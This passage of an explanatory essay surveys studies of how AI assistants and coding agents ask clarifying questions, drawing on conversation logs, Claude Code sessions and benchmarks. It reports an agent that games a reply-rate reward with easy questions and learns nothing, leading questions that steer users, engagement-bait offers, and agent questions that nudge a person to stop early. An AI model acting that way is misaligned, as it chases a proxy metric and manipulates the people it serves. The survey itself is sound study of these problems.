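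The agent rewarded only for getting answers is the clearest example in this literature of a system that engaged people without learning from them. It settled on a few questions that people like to answer, mostly about colours and the time of day. A developer who tracked only the reply rate would have chosen this agent, even though its image model learned nothing useful from the replies.

To get replies, even the successful agent changed its questions over the eight months, asking more about materials, colours and whether something was in the picture, and less about what people were doing and why. That did no harm here, since a model can learn a lot about photographs without asking "why". But "why" questions did fairly well in the ClarifyDelphi test of which questions bear on a moral judgement. An assistant that learned from reply rates might stop asking Marta why one brother should choose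 first, just because such questions take effort to answer.

A system might also learn to ask questions that suggest an answer. Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022) explains that "What type of animal is that?" may get a sarcastic reply or none, while "Is that a dog I see?" is more likely to get "No, that's a deer". The wrong guess is harmless there because the photographer can recognize a deer, but Marta might go along with a wrong guess about what she considers fair.

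Krishna and colleagues could measure learning because other people could look at the held-out pictures and give the right answers, but nobody else can give Marta's answers.

### How often assistants ask in ordinary conversations

Most later evidence comes from logs of conversations that people started themselves. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared about 55,000 conversations with OpenAI's models, about 13,000 with Microsoft's Bing Chat, and 490 in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the function of each message, and its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a small sample.

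The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while their users did so in 6% of theirs. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models are three times less likely than humans to seek clarification, but this compares assistants with users, who have different jobs in a conversation. The people who played the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. They were mostly helping with things like bookings, so their comparison with the models is rough, but it gives little reason to think that a good assistant would ask three times as often.

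The difference in follow-ups is more convincing. Users of the models made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as the models did. Many of these were probably requests for more work ("Can you make it longer?"), which an assistant has no reason to make. But when a person played the assistant, users made only 1.7 times as many as the assistant did, so human assistants evidently did ask for further information.

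The models tended to say more instead. Shaikh and colleagues judged that 45% of the models' turns gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for human assistants. Corrections and rephrased requests made up about 23% of people's turns with models and 7% with human assistants. In the conversations with OpenAI's models, 12% of first messages showed signs of a misunderstanding, such as the person repeating an earlier request. After such a message, the next one also showed signs of a misunderstanding 30% of the time. An early question might have prevented some of these problems, although some requests are hard and would have gone badly anyway.

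These logs are from older models. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of its attempts at tasks that involved finding information, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%, although users often left out requirements. Of all 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

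A question can even make the result worse. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent succeeded when it worked from the original request without asking. The simulated users had invented a preference because they were asked for one.

### Claude Code and the people who interrupt it

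Coding agents provide the largest logs of systems that both ask and act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked more than twice as often as on the simplest and, according to Anthropic's summary, more than twice as often as people interrupted it. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response.

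The reasons for stopping were mostly practical:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Choices between approaches could reveal something about a person's values, such as whether they prefer simple code to fast code, whereas an agent learns nothing about anyone's values by asking for a password. These choices also concern the part of the work that people tend to keep for themselves. In another analysis, of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

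The most common reason people gave for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Some of these interruptions probably supplied information that Claude should have asked for. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Claude also did the classifying, and for privacy reasons Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying sessions.

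*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found much less asking. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who publish their logs, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it was writing, and people interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. People pushed back after about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken.

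Baumann and colleagues call the difference from Anthropic's figures surprising. Definitions may explain part of it. Their example of an agent asking is a call to a special tool that presents the user with options. If they counted only such calls, they missed questions that Claude wrote as ordinary text. The developers they studied are also early adopters working on public projects, and 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Neither study establishes how often Claude Code asks questions, but in both, people who wanted to change the agent's course often had to speak up without being asked.

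In their logs, people also seem more likely to interrupt when the agent has finished a plan and is about to carry it out. The command the agent uses at that point makes up 0.1% of all agent actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. A finished plan seems to work rather like a question, because it gives people something definite to object to before any code changes. Marta might likewise object to a list of who gets which painting, even if she had nothing to say about fairness in general.

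### What developers tell their models to do

Developers' written rules follow similar reasoning to the restaurant example. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, describes a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts more weight on proceeding when instructions are incomplete. OpenAI expects agents to fill in the details themselves while controlling side effects.

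Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. It treats this as a safety measure that supplements permissions and human oversight.

A rule based on side effects works well for deleting files. It protects Marta less, because a draft letter to her brothers has no side effects until she sends it. An assistant following the rule could reasonably fill in "equal shares" without asking her.

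The written rules also describe intended behavior. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. What the user says can matter as much as the developer's rule. In *PersonaCUABench*, on tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked a question in 78% of attempts when the user had asked to review the action first, mostly to confirm it. They asked in 16% of attempts when the user had told them to go ahead.

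### Questions that keep a conversation going

Chat assistants often end a reply with an offer, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a checklist?" The offer may be useful, but it also invites another message, so a company that wants people to keep chatting has a reason to encourage it. Training that rewards interactivity could encourage such questions whether or not users' answers improve anything.

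The log studies don't measure how common this is. Shaikh and colleagues' category of follow-ups would include both an offer of a checklist and a question about who nursed the father. Reply rates don't separate the two either, as the example of the agent that asked about shirt colours shows.

As with the colleague's name in the restaurant example, the test is whether different answers would lead to different work. If Marta's assistant asks whether she would also like a eulogy, her answer decides whether it writes another document but doesn't change the division. If it asks how she feels about the letter and then writes much the same thing whatever she says, the question only makes the conversation longer. Developers could check this by rerunning a conversation with a different answer and comparing the results.

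Some agents ask questions that would end the work too early. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a person directing coding agents to make a program run faster. The agents asked the person 35 multiple-choice questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. The person mostly wanted further improvement. Every large improvement came after the person asked a question that sent the agent to a different part of the problem or challenged its claim to have reached a limit. This is only one project, but it shows that a question can steer a person towards settling for less. Marta's assistant could do the same by asking whether she is happy to go with equal shares.

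### What is missing from the logs

A log records what people typed, which may not be what they wanted. When a user doesn't object to a reply, it is hard to tell whether they were satisfied with it. This is especially hard if the system asked a question first, because *Is That Clear?* found that people checked replies less carefully after answering questions.

Baumann and colleagues' data omits some failures, because a session usually goes unrecorded if the developer abandons everything the agent wrote. An AI judge gave the recorded sessions an average of 73.2 out of 100 for success. If a fifth of all sessions were missing for this reason and each scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6.

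Logs also lack a comparison group, which makes it easy to misjudge the effect of asking. Suppose an agent gets 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It succeeds at 90% of the easy tasks whether or not it asks. On hard tasks it succeeds 40% of the time without a question and 50% with one. If it asks about 10 of the easy tasks and 60 of the hard ones, it will succeed at 56% of the tasks it asks about and 75% of the rest. Someone reading the log might conclude that questions do harm, although they raised the success rate on hard tasks and made no difference on easy ones.

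Real agents ask more questions about hard tasks. Anthropic found this in Claude Code. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked questions in 7.5% of attempts at information tasks that they also failed in the original wording, compared with 2.9% for tasks that they completed in that wording. *PersonaCUABench* therefore tested the effect of asking by intervening, rather than just comparing attempts with and without questions.

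A company with millions of users could do something similar. In a random sample of conversations where its assistant was about to ask a question, the company could have it answer directly instead. It could then invite both the users who were asked and those who weren't to give a few held-out judgements. The difference in how accurately the assistant predicted the two groups' judgements would show how much it had learned by asking. Some users would decline the invitation, because answering such questions takes patience.
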